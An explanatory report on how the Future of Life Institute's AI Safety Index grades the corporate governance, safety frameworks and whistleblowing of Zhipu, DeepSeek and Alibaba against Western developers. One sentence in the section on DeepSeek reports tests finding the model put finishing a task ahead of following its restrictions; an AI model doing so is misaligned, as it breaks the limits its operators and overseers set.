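# How AI Safety Indices Grade the Governance of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba

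## What is being graded, and by whom?

An AI safety index compares how companies that build advanced AI systems deal with the risks of those systems. The Future of Life Institute, an independent non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, publishes one called the AI Safety Index ("the Index"). Its staff gather evidence on the leading developers, and a panel of outside experts uses that evidence to assign letter grades from A+ to F. The evidence includes technical practices, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and corporate matters, such as its legal form, who oversees it, and how much say its safety staff have in what it releases.

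The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in its July 2026 edition. Six are from the United States and Europe (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral), and three are Chinese (Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba). Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D-, and DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed.

### The three Chinese companies

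Zhipu is a Beijing company that specialises in AI models and develops the GLM family of language models. It grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and its shareholders include state-backed investors, meaning funds or companies financed or managed by central or local government bodies. Abroad it uses the name Z.ai, which the Index has also used since December 2025; earlier editions use "Zhipu AI".

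DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, also does little besides building models. It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer, and its models carry the company's name. In November 2026, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, described version 4.1 as the latest. The article covers tests by a Chinese safety company, which found large safety improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions.

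Alibaba is a conglomerate with businesses in online retail and cloud computing. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and it employs more than 100,000 people, which makes it far larger than Zhipu or DeepSeek. A team inside the group develops the Qwen models. The Index grades Alibaba Cloud, the group's computing arm, not the listed parent.

### Four editions

Zhipu has been in the Index from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies, and the institute included Zhipu so that the list would represent leading developers worldwide. The institute added DeepSeek in the Summer 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), because of its efficient training methods and growing influence in China. It added Alibaba Cloud in the next edition, Winter 2025, also titled *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute released that edition on 2 December, and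 its Cumming (2025) announced the release in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

| Edition | Published | Companies | Indicators | Panellists | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | D (1.11) | not covered | not covered |
| Summer 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | F (0.62) | F (0.37) | not covered |
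| Winter 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | D (1.12) | D (1.02) | D- (0.98) |
| Summer 2026 | July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) |

These scores have probably changed more than the companies themselves. Between July and December 2025, DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and Zhipu 0.50, while no Western company moved by more than about a third of a point. In the same interval, the institute revised the indicators and changed the panel. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, became the first panellist based in China, and the December edition included a summary of Chinese regulation for the graders. A better-informed panel cannot fully explain the rise, because Zeng and the regulatory summary both stayed for Summer 2026 and the two scores fell again. Outsiders cannot determine the cause because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

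The edition to use is Summer 2026, which the web page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still presented as current on 17 November 2026. The institute publishes twice a year, however, and has released a winter edition each December so far. DeepSeek may not appear in the next edition. It had no model in the top ten of the public leaderboard that the institute consulted in April 2026, but the institute kept it for "one additional iteration" because of its sustained research investment. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the selection date.

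### From evidence to grade

The Index has six graded domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Each domain contains four to ten indicators, which are bodies of evidence such as a company's whistleblowing policy or its results on a safety benchmark. Panellists read the indicators and then grade the domain, but they do not grade individual indicators.

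For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company policies, technical documentation, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey in April. They organized the evidence into grading sheets, which explain what each indicator covers and why it is in the Index, and give the findings for each company. Each domain's sheet also summarizes the relevant Chinese rules. The edition kept 35 indicators from the previous winter and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both are under Current Harms, so the governance indicators did not change.

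Seven panellists received the sheets: Zeng, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Robert Trager of Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise, using standards that did not vary with a company's size or country. The institute then averaged the panellists' grades into a score for each domain, and the six domain scores into an overall score.

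Within a domain, however, the institute fixed no weights, which affects how much the grades can reveal about corporate power. Of the 37 indicators, the two most directly relevant to corporate power are Company Structure and Mandate, in the Governance and Accountability domain, and Risk Governance, in the Safety Frameworks domain. Each shares its domain with three others. A panellist who weighed all four evenly would give each a quarter of the domain grade, or one twenty-fourth of the overall grade, so the two together would make up a twelfth. The instructions would equally allow a panellist to treat legal structure as the most important part of governance, or to pass over it and grade mostly on whistleblowing, the subject of the other three indicators in Governance and Accountability.

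The letters follow the American grade-point scale: A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to D- at 0.7 and F at 0. The published scores show that a company has to reach a letter's number to earn that letter, since Alibaba's 0.87 is graded D- and xAI's 0.65 is graded F.

An F for a domain therefore does not necessarily mean that every panellist gave zero. Zhipu's six domain grades in Summer 2026 were three Fs, a D-, a D and a C-. Replacing each domain's average with the number for its letter grade gives an overall score of 0.57, well below the 0.88 that the institute published. The difference comes from rounding the averages to letter grades, and some of it must come from panellists who gave Zhipu more than an F in domains where its average was still below 0.7.

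Small differences between companies mean very little on this scale. If all seven panellists graded a domain and one of them raised Zhipu from F to D-, its overall score would rise by 0.7 divided by 42, or about 0.017. Only 0.01 separates Zhipu from Alibaba, so one panellist's choice between adjacent grades could decide which ranks higher. Anthropic, at 2.66, is too far ahead of both for one such change to close the gap.

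### What the panel could see

Most of the evidence is public, and companies decide what to make public. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot check official company statements and has to take them as true. The survey was meant to fill some of the gaps by asking about whistleblowing, outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams. Zhipu answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so the panel had only public material for those two.

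That material is thin. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and the developer had published the result by the launch date in only nine of those. For 813 releases, the researchers found no safety disclosure. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, which is the ambiguity the institute describes. A low grade in these conditions is therefore good evidence that a company publishes little, but weaker evidence about its internal safety practices.

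In Summer 2025, when Zhipu and DeepSeek both failed, the Future of Life Institute also cautioned that the Index scores companies on self-governance and information-sharing, norms "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture", and that China already regulated advanced AI and so relied less on companies' own rules. The 2026 grading sheets leave the matter to the panel. Their introduction describes it as unclear whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or draft laws and standards not yet in force, which are common in China.

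Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Their outlook probably makes the grades harsher across the board, but it does less to explain why one company ranks above another. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This objection has some basis, since reviewers in 2024 criticised Meta for publishing the weights of its most advanced models, on the grounds that users could strip out the safeguards. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published weights too.

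### Who can stop a release?

Much of what the panel looks for in a company's governance should be in its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. By Summer 2026, five of the nine companies had published one, but Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had not.

A framework can name a committee without giving it any power. Decision authority matters most. This is the practical power to release, delay, restrict or stop a model, regardless of who holds it on paper. For open-weight models, this power is concentrated at the moment of release, because a company cannot recall files that other people have already copied.

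The panel clearly cares about who has the authority to make decisions. In its recommendations for 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Reviewers could raise these points because both companies had published documents to examine. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba received identically worded advice, beginning with a call to publish a full safety framework and governance structure, even though Zhipu has state-backed shareholders, DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba's AI business is part of a listed conglomerate.

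The central question is whether grading a company on its legal form and published policies shows who can stop a release. A company where one identifiable person could halt a model tomorrow might still get a poor grade because no document describes that power. Another might get a better grade by publishing a clear chain of responsibility that a founder, a major shareholder or a government office can bypass.

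## What do the criteria on structure, boards and safety teams reward?

The Future of Life Institute's Company Structure and Mandate criterion covers a company's legal form and owners, while its Risk Governance criterion covers the people and committees who decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A company can do well on one and less well on the other. Anthropic, for example, has an unusual legal form designed to restrain its investors, but its chief executive makes the final decision on whether to release a model.

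### Legal form and ownership

Under Company Structure and Mandate, the institute assesses whether a company's legal structure, ownership and fiduciary obligations (the legal duties directors owe to the company and its shareholders) would let it put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure when the stakes are high. The institute records any lasting commitment to safety, social welfare or sharing the benefits of AI, but concentrates on legally binding mechanisms that constrain managers or shareholders.

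The institute's three examples of such mechanisms are public benefit corporations, capped equity and "empowered governance bodies", such as a trust that can appoint directors. A public benefit corporation is a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Capped equity limits how much investors can earn.

The rationale is that an ordinary for-profit company may have a legal duty to put shareholders' returns first, even when its products pose significant risks to society. The institute expects this to matter most when companies are racing to release models. If a company writes safety into its directors' duties, the directors have legal grounds to accept lower profits.

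All three mechanisms therefore address shareholder pressure on managers to deliver profit. Benefit-corporation status gives managers a legal defence against that pressure, a cap reduces what investors gain from a rushed release, and an independent trust takes some of the power to choose directors away from investors. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), reviewers concluded that companies without independent oversight could not resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners on safety. They called Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's original one promising.

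The legal part of this argument is probably weaker than the commercial part. Directors of ordinary companies usually have wide discretion over business decisions, which would often cover delaying a product to make it safer. But investors can still replace directors or decline to fund the next model, so directors face pressure even when the law doesn't require them to yield. The mechanisms offer less protection when the pressure comes from elsewhere, such as a parent company, a founder or a government.

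### The structures used as models

Anthropic's structure is the fullest example. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has five members with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can appoint and remove a growing share of the directors, rising to a majority within four years as Anthropic passes time and funding milestones. Anthropic must also notify the Trust of actions that could significantly alter the company. When a trustee leaves, the remaining trustees choose a successor in consultation with Anthropic.

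This gives the Trust only indirect power over a release. It chooses directors, who oversee the chief executive, who decides whether to release the model. Its influence in practice depends on how many directors it has appointed, but the institute's entry gives no current number because it repeats the text from Summer 2025. Under a "failsafe" provision, a supermajority of shareholders can also change the arrangement, although the majority they need increases as the Trust's powers grow.

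OpenAI's structure has changed more often. It began as a non-profit and later created a for-profit arm that limited investors' returns, though it did not make the size of the limit clear. In December 2024 it proposed releasing the business from the non-profit's control. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the non-profit's chairman announced that it would keep control.

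OpenAI completed its reorganization in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices across the organization, including the for-profit company.

The two models give overseers different financial interests, which matters for the institute's argument. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation held equity worth about $130 billion after the reorganization and will receive more if the business reaches a valuation milestone. The Foundation's directors therefore have a reason to want the company's value to rise, although the Foundation uses its wealth for charitable purposes, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from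 AI risks.

xAI's history illustrates how fragile a legal commitment can be. The company registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit and became a benefit corporation the following month. It gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it, and was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026. Benefit-corporation status binds a company only for as long as the people who can amend its charter want to keep it.

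The other six companies get almost no description. The entries for Meta, Mistral and all three Chinese companies read only "For-profit company", and Google DeepMind's adds only that it is part of Google. A panellist can learn from such an entry that the staff found no special mechanism for protecting safety, but not who owns the company or how much control the owners have.

### How much does legal form affect the grade?

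The three whistleblowing indicators in Governance and Accountability cover how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. The institute's staff assessed quality by scoring each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, most of them taken from international standards. They gave zero wherever they had no information.

Some of these points do concern power at the top of a company. One is whether employees have a separate channel for reporting senior executives, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee. OpenAI and Google scored 10 on this, and the other seven companies scored zero. Anthropic's zero is surprising because, under its safety framework, reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of risk, go to at least one board member. The staff who scored the companies may have wanted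 a channel that covered all senior executives.

The institute gives panellists a scale for the domain as a whole:

| Grade | Governance and Accountability |
|---|---|
| A | Clear, enforceable accountability at all levels, with strong whistleblowing, legal and oversight systems |
| B | Defined roles and accountability measures, with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency |
| C | Basic mechanisms that are unclear or applied inconsistently |
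| D | Vague roles and few channels for reporting or oversight |
| F | No credible accountability, with governance absent or only nominal |

The scale does not require a company to restrain its shareholders. An ordinary for-profit company with clear responsibilities and excellent whistleblowing protection could in principle get a good grade.

The Summer 2026 results suggest that whistleblowing policy accounted for most of the difference between companies' grades. Meta received a D+ and Mistral an F, although their entries on legal structure are identical, so legal form cannot explain the gap unless panellists relied on outside knowledge of the companies. Meta's average score for whistleblowing policy was 4.7 and Mistral's was 0.5. Google DeepMind, which also has no special legal structure, received a C-, only one step below OpenAI, which has a controlling foundation. Google's whistleblowing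 score was 5.6 and OpenAI's was 5.4.

Legal form may have mattered more at the top, where Anthropic received a B. But Anthropic also had the highest whistleblowing score, 5.7, and a better recent record than OpenAI of handling employees' disagreements with management, so the Trust's effect on the grade is impossible to isolate. The Future of Life Institute discusses only whistleblowing when it summarizes the panel's findings on this domain.

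### Who makes decisions about risk?

The Risk Governance criterion deals more directly with decision authority. The institute assesses whether a company has assigned clear responsibility for risk, whether anyone independent oversees the people responsible, and whether there are enough layers of review that one failure would not let a dangerous model through. The institute again cites commercial pressure in its rationale, since independent oversight is supposed to prevent conflicts of interest when safety and profit diverge.

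The Risk Governance indicator comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit that rates companies' published safety frameworks. The institute uses the four parts of SaferAI's scheme as the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain. Three cover identifying risks, setting thresholds for them, and reducing them. Risk Governance covers the organization meant to carry out this work. SaferAI shared its underlying evidence with the institute, but the Index's own panel does the grading.

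The institute divides Risk Governance into six parts and lists relevant provisions of the EU AI Code of Practice beside each. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.1, the most important provision for corporate authority, requires signatories to define who is responsible, at every level of the company, for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. It distinguishes responsibility for owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, checking that the process works, and overseeing the whole system.

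| Part | What the EU Code expects | An example that goes some way | An example that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Decisions to proceed depend on whether risks are acceptable, and responsible staff have enough resources (Measures 4.2, 8.1 and 8.2) | Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions and the chief executive has the final say | Google DeepMind: no role identified as the decision-maker |
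| Advice and challenge | At least one member of management supports and monitors risk management (8.1) | OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and recommends safeguards | Google DeepMind: no executive risk officer |
| Audit | Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate (8.1) | Anthropic: an outside review about once a year | Meta: no audit function described |
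| Oversight | A board committee or independent body supervises risk management (8.1) | OpenAI: a board committee can reverse decisions | Google DeepMind: no board risk committee named |
| Culture | Staff can challenge decisions and report problems without retaliation (8.3) | Anthropic: anonymous reporting and protection for those who report | Google DeepMind: no reporting mechanism in its framework |
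| Transparency | Companies document and report their safety decisions (Commitment 7 and Measures 1.3 and 10.1) | Anthropic: risk reports every three to six months | xAI: intends to publish updates, possibly with redactions |

The institute presents the EU Code as background that panellists do not have to follow, along with laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to describe their internal governance. Illinois also requires an independent audit every year. American companies therefore probably produced some of the governance documents that earn them credit in response to regulation. The institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and EU approached.

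There is much less Chinese material for this indicator. The institute found no applicable binding national rules, and the local rules it describes, in Shanghai and Shenzhen, do not cover the three companies. It also summarizes a voluntary standard that covers whether senior leaders set risk policies, provide resources and assign responsibilities.

### Advice, vetoes and safety teams

OpenAI has the clearest written rule letting a body outside management stop a release. Its Safety Advisory Group examines test results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. Leadership can accept or reject that advice. The Safety and Security Committee receives information about the decision and "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action".

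The panel's objection to the executives' override makes sense even though the committee has a veto. The committee can reverse a disputed decision only if its members learn about it in time, which for an open-weight model means before the files are public. If the advisory group's recommendation were binding, a release it opposed would not go ahead just because the committee was slow to act.

Anthropic gives its safety officer a formal role in approving models, but the chief executive decides whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Trust receive the decision and the risk report afterwards. The institute found it unclear whether either could veto the decision. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its model adds little to the risks competitors already create.

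Meta also names a decision-maker, its Chief AI Officer, who approves deployment. A Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for the risk assessments. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but the framework gives it no stated power over deployment, which the panel counted as a weakness. A clear chain of command therefore satisfies only part of the indicator, because panellists also want someone outside that chain who can intervene.

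Google DeepMind's framework requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release, but does not identify that body. An earlier version named several councils. The institute also found no mention of a board-level risk or audit committee in the framework, though Google's parent company could still have one.

Companies receive credit for audits even when those audits examine something narrower than the decision to release a model. Anthropic's annual review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the correct people approved a model without judging whether it was safe. OpenAI's framework requires independent audits of security controls for models with high-risk capabilities. These audits are useful, but they do not test whether the Safety Advisory Group is independent.

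The institute covers safety teams mainly under culture. For OpenAI, it names the heads of two teams and lists subjects such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and tests for dangerous capabilities. For Meta, it gives little more than team names. These entries show that a company employs people to work on safety, but not whether a team can delay a release if its managers disagree. Reviewers nevertheless raised the Safety Frameworks grades of Zhipu and Alibaba slightly because both had dedicated safety teams.

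The grading scale for this domain also rewards documents. An A requires a comprehensive framework with risk thresholds, safeguards and governance. A C allows a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or governance detail, and an F means the company has no credible framework.

Companies can weaken a safety framework even after publishing it. Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In 2026 it replaced that promise with conditions that depend on competitors, arguing that strict measures by one company could be counterproductive. The panel criticized Anthropic for the change, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their own commitments.

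Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust when it made this change, so an independent trust and a public mission do not guarantee the safety policy that the panel prefers. The structure requires the company to pursue a public purpose, but people who share that purpose can disagree about whether pausing alone would serve it. The change therefore does not necessarily show, as a critic might argue, that the structure failed under competitive pressure.

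### Indicators that disappeared after 2024

The Future of Life Institute's first edition, in 2024, covered boards and executives more fully. Its ten indicators under Governance and Accountability included separate ones for company structure, the board of directors, leadership, internal review and the mission statement. Only one indicator concerned whistleblowing, and it also covered non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts that stop people from criticizing a company.

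By Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute had cut the governance domain to four indicators, and it kept that number in Summer 2026. Between the first edition and the latest, governance lost six indicators, while the Index as a whole lost a net five. Whistleblowing went from one of the domain's ten indicators to three of its four.

Some of the earlier subjects are still covered elsewhere. Risk Governance covers internal review and board oversight, the word "mandate" in the current structure indicator could include a company's mission, and military use returned in 2026 as an indicator under Current Harms. But boards and leadership no longer have their own indicators.

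This matters most for companies without a published safety framework. When the board had a separate indicator, the institute's staff had an obvious place to record information from company filings or press reports. Under Risk Governance, they look mainly at what a framework says about the board, and the entry on oversight for Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba is "Not applicable".

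## What did graders record about the three firms, and how did the grades follow?

Panellists who graded Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Summer 2026 had almost no information about who runs them. The Future of Life Institute listed the legal structure of each as "For-profit company" and wrote "Not applicable" for most of the risk governance rows. The governance grades were therefore based largely on whistleblowing, on which the institute had a little material for Alibaba and almost none for the other two.

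### Entries on risk decisions

Only the decision-making row has any text for the three companies; the rows on advice, audit and oversight have none. The institute quotes an industry pledge that all three have signed, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework of July 2025. Under the pledge, companies should "designate a leader responsible for AI security and safety" and set up teams for risk assessment and governance. The institute says it includes this text only for reference, because none of the three has published its own framework. It doesn't name a responsible leader at any of them or record whether they have appointed one.

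In the other three rows, "not applicable" means that a company has published no safety framework for the institute to check. The Chinese companies and Mistral received this entry, and they may or may not have an audit committee or a risk officer. xAI has published a framework, so the institute could report that the document identifies no oversight body and mentions no audits.

Under culture, the institute lists a Safety Center at Zhipu, an entry the other two firms lack. The center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Alibaba's entry in that row is "Not applicable", although reviewers gave Alibaba credit for a safety team too. They probably relied on other evidence, since the institute elsewhere describes safety work at two levels of Alibaba, by the Qwen team and by the group's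 security team. The institute does not say in either description whether the staff can hold back a model.

These rows omit Zhipu's most relevant promise. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promise to assign roles and responsibilities for safety, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The institute quotes these commitments for Mistral, which also signed them, but gives only the Chinese pledge for Zhipu. It records Zhipu's signature under Information Sharing instead, and notes that the company has not published the safety framework it promised.

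Information Sharing also has an entry on Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, who signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The institute lists no other chief executive among the nine companies as a signatory. Zhang's signature might suggest that he would be willing to stop a dangerous project, but it is weak evidence about a particular release. The entry does not cover his authority inside the company.

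The panel gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- for Safety Frameworks and DeepSeek an F. It gave the companies a little credit for their signed pledges, though one reviewer called them "generic and used only as a reference". That criticism seems fair, because the pledge calls for a company to appoint someone and the institute had no evidence of an appointment.

### One label for very different owners

The phrase "For-profit company" leaves out Zhipu's state-backed investors, DeepSeek's link to High-Flyer, and Alibaba Cloud's place in a listed group. The institute defines the indicator to include a company's ownership model, and it did describe the owners of some other companies. It listed Google as Google DeepMind's parent and noted that SpaceX bought xAI in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Alibaba Cloud is part of Alibaba much as Google DeepMind is part of Google, but its entry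 does not mention a parent.

The staff probably used the phrase as a default when they found no legally binding commitment to safety. This would be reasonable if ownership mattered only when it produced such a commitment.

Being labelled ordinary companies may also have counted against the three firms. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers considered OpenAI's new form, a public benefit corporation, better than a purely for-profit one.

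### What separated companies with the same label?

The six companies with the for-profit label received governance grades from C- to F, broadly in line with their whistleblowing evidence:

| Company | Whistleblowing policy score, out of 10 | Disputes with employees in the institute's record | Governance and Accountability, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Several claims of retaliation, at least one of which a judge dismissed | C- |
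| Meta | 4.7 | Action to stop a former director from promoting a critical memoir | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | Dismissal of an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault | D- |
| Mistral | 0.5 | None found | F |
| Zhipu | 0.0 | None found | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None found | F |

A company could score well without publishing its whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind has no public policy, and the institute gave it only 2 out of 10 for accessibility, but it earned most of its points by describing its internal policy in the institute's survey. Meta also relied partly on survey answers. Zhipu returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section, which made up 16 of the 35 questions. It scored zero because the institute had no information, and it would have received the same score if it had a policy that only employees could read.

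Alibaba's 0.5 comes from the Alibaba Group Code of Ethics. Under the code, employees report breaches of the law, the code or group policy to a Compliance Officer, and the company promises not to retaliate. The institute gave Alibaba 7 out of 10 for the range of misconduct employees can report. It gave 2 out of 10 on each of five other items, including the choice of reporting channels and protection against retaliation. Alibaba scored zero on the remaining 23 items, including all four about AI safety.

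The code is also old. The institute links to an exhibit on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website with a filing number from 2014, the year Alibaba listed in New York. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both date from 2026. Alibaba may well have newer procedures, because the code refers to whistleblower rules that the company can update. But the document that earned the points is a general corporate code from long before the Qwen models, and it does not show who handles a warning that a model is unsafe.

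Alibaba also has the only recorded dispute among the three Chinese companies. In August 2021, an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after complaining internally. Alibaba fired the manager, but in November it fired the employee too, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging its reputation. It also fired ten employees who had publicized the case inside the company. A vice president who had resigned over the case then sued her for defamation and denied ignoring her complaint.

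This case is serious evidence about how Alibaba treated people who spoke up, but weaker evidence about AI safety in 2026, because it did not concern a model and happened almost five years before the grading. The institute told panellists to give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence. Reviewers still cited the dismissal as retaliation and judged Alibaba's record inconsistent with its written policy.

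Alibaba's grade is hard to explain from these two kinds of evidence. Its policy score equals Mistral's, its record of disputes is worse, and its structural entry is identical, yet it received a D- and Mistral an F. xAI also received an F, despite a higher policy score of 1.0. Some panellists may have preferred Alibaba's old code, which they could read, to Mistral's brief statement that it has a policy. The gap between the two firms could also be tiny, since an average of 0.70 earns a D- and 0.69 earns an F.

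For Zhipu and DeepSeek, the institute found no reports of retaliation, disputes over non-disclosure agreements or leaks. Panellists disagreed about how to interpret this. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral, while others recognized the absence of reported incidents. In its summary, the institute takes the missing reports as evidence of neither good accountability nor failure. This is the right reading for companies that publish so little, because reports could be missing whether employees feel safe or are afraid to speak. However, an F means "no credible accountability framework" on the institute's scale, and a lack of evidence can't support that conclusion.

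The institute is less careful in its advice to the companies. It tells all three that they have no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, "even absent reported incidents". That fairly describes the evidence on Zhipu and DeepSeek, but not on Alibaba, whose entries include both a reported incident and a Compliance Officer who receives complaints.

### One sentence on Chinese rules

The governance sheet opens with a one-sentence summary of the relevant Chinese rules: China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. The summary does not cover the structure indicator, and it leaves out directors' duties, the rights of state shareholders and the role of the Communist Party in companies.

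The general introduction to the grading sheets gave panellists some information about state power. In it, the institute explains that Chinese rules require security assessments before deployment, and that authorities can suspend a service, remove an app from stores or revoke a licence. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. These powers affect who can stop a product, but the institute does not connect them to any company's governance entry.

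Beside the American companies' whistleblowing entries, the institute summarizes laws in California and Illinois that protect employees who report catastrophic risks and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. For the Chinese companies, it states that no equivalent exists. A panellist could grade the Chinese companies lower for this, since employees without legal protection depend more on their employer's own policy, or more leniently, since no law had required the companies to write one.

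### Why did the grades fall?

The panel graded all three companies only in the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, which used the same four governance indicators.

| Company | Governance and Accountability, Winter 2025 | Governance and Accountability, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- |
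| Zhipu | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| Mistral | not covered | F |

In December, Alibaba had a higher governance grade than Meta. By July, Alibaba's grade was two steps below Meta's, and Zhipu and DeepSeek, which had the same grade as Meta in December, were failing.

New evidence about the Chinese companies probably does not explain this. In the Summer 2026 sheet, the institute marks some entries as updates and others as repeats from earlier editions. It marks no governance updates for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and labels Alibaba's one incident a repeat. The better-documented companies did supply new material. Anthropic published the whistleblowing policy it had promised in December, and Meta answered the survey, which it had not done for the previous edition. The institute grades against absolute standards, so better evidence from Anthropic should not lower Zhipu's grade.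 But panellists who have just read a detailed policy may grade an empty entry more harshly.

xAI provides a useful comparison. It did not answer the 2026 survey, so the institute scored its whistleblowing policy using its answers from the previous edition. Its governance grade still fell from D to F. The sale to SpaceX was new and might account for some of the fall, but the same drop at three companies with little fresh whistleblowing evidence suggests that the grading became harsher towards thin records.

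A change of panel could have produced that effect even if no grader changed their mind. Six of the eight Winter panellists stayed, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left, and Robert Trager joined. Suppose all eight had graded Zhipu in December, the two who later left had each given it a C (2.0), and the other six had averaged 0.67. The overall average would have been 1.0, a D. If those six had repeated their grades in July and the new member had given an F, the average would have fallen to 0.57, an F.

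The written comments also suggest a change in judgement. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers commended safety practices required by Chinese law, and that domestic rules gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability on some indicators than Western ones. It also praised Zhipu's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as a step towards external oversight. In Summer 2026, the Institute told all three companies that their ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. It called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity".

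The two remarks about deference are compatible, because a company can sensibly obey the authorities in an emergency and still need its own plan for controlling very advanced AI, which was the subject of the later criticism. But the emphasis shifted from crediting companies for following state rules to criticizing them for doing little beyond what those rules require. That shift would lower the grades of companies whose safety practices are mainly responses to regulation, even if their conduct stayed the same.

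The Winter sheets compared companies' practices with the EU Code, and the institute also added the American state laws to the Summer sheets. These laws may have given panellists a more concrete idea of what a whistleblowing system should contain.

Safety Frameworks grades moved differently. Zhipu stayed at D-, DeepSeek stayed at F, and Alibaba rose from F to D-, which suggests that the panel did not simply become harsher towards Chinese companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek had both averaged 0.55 in Winter 2025, so Alibaba must have gained at least 0.15 to reach D-. The credit it received for its safety team may explain the improvement.

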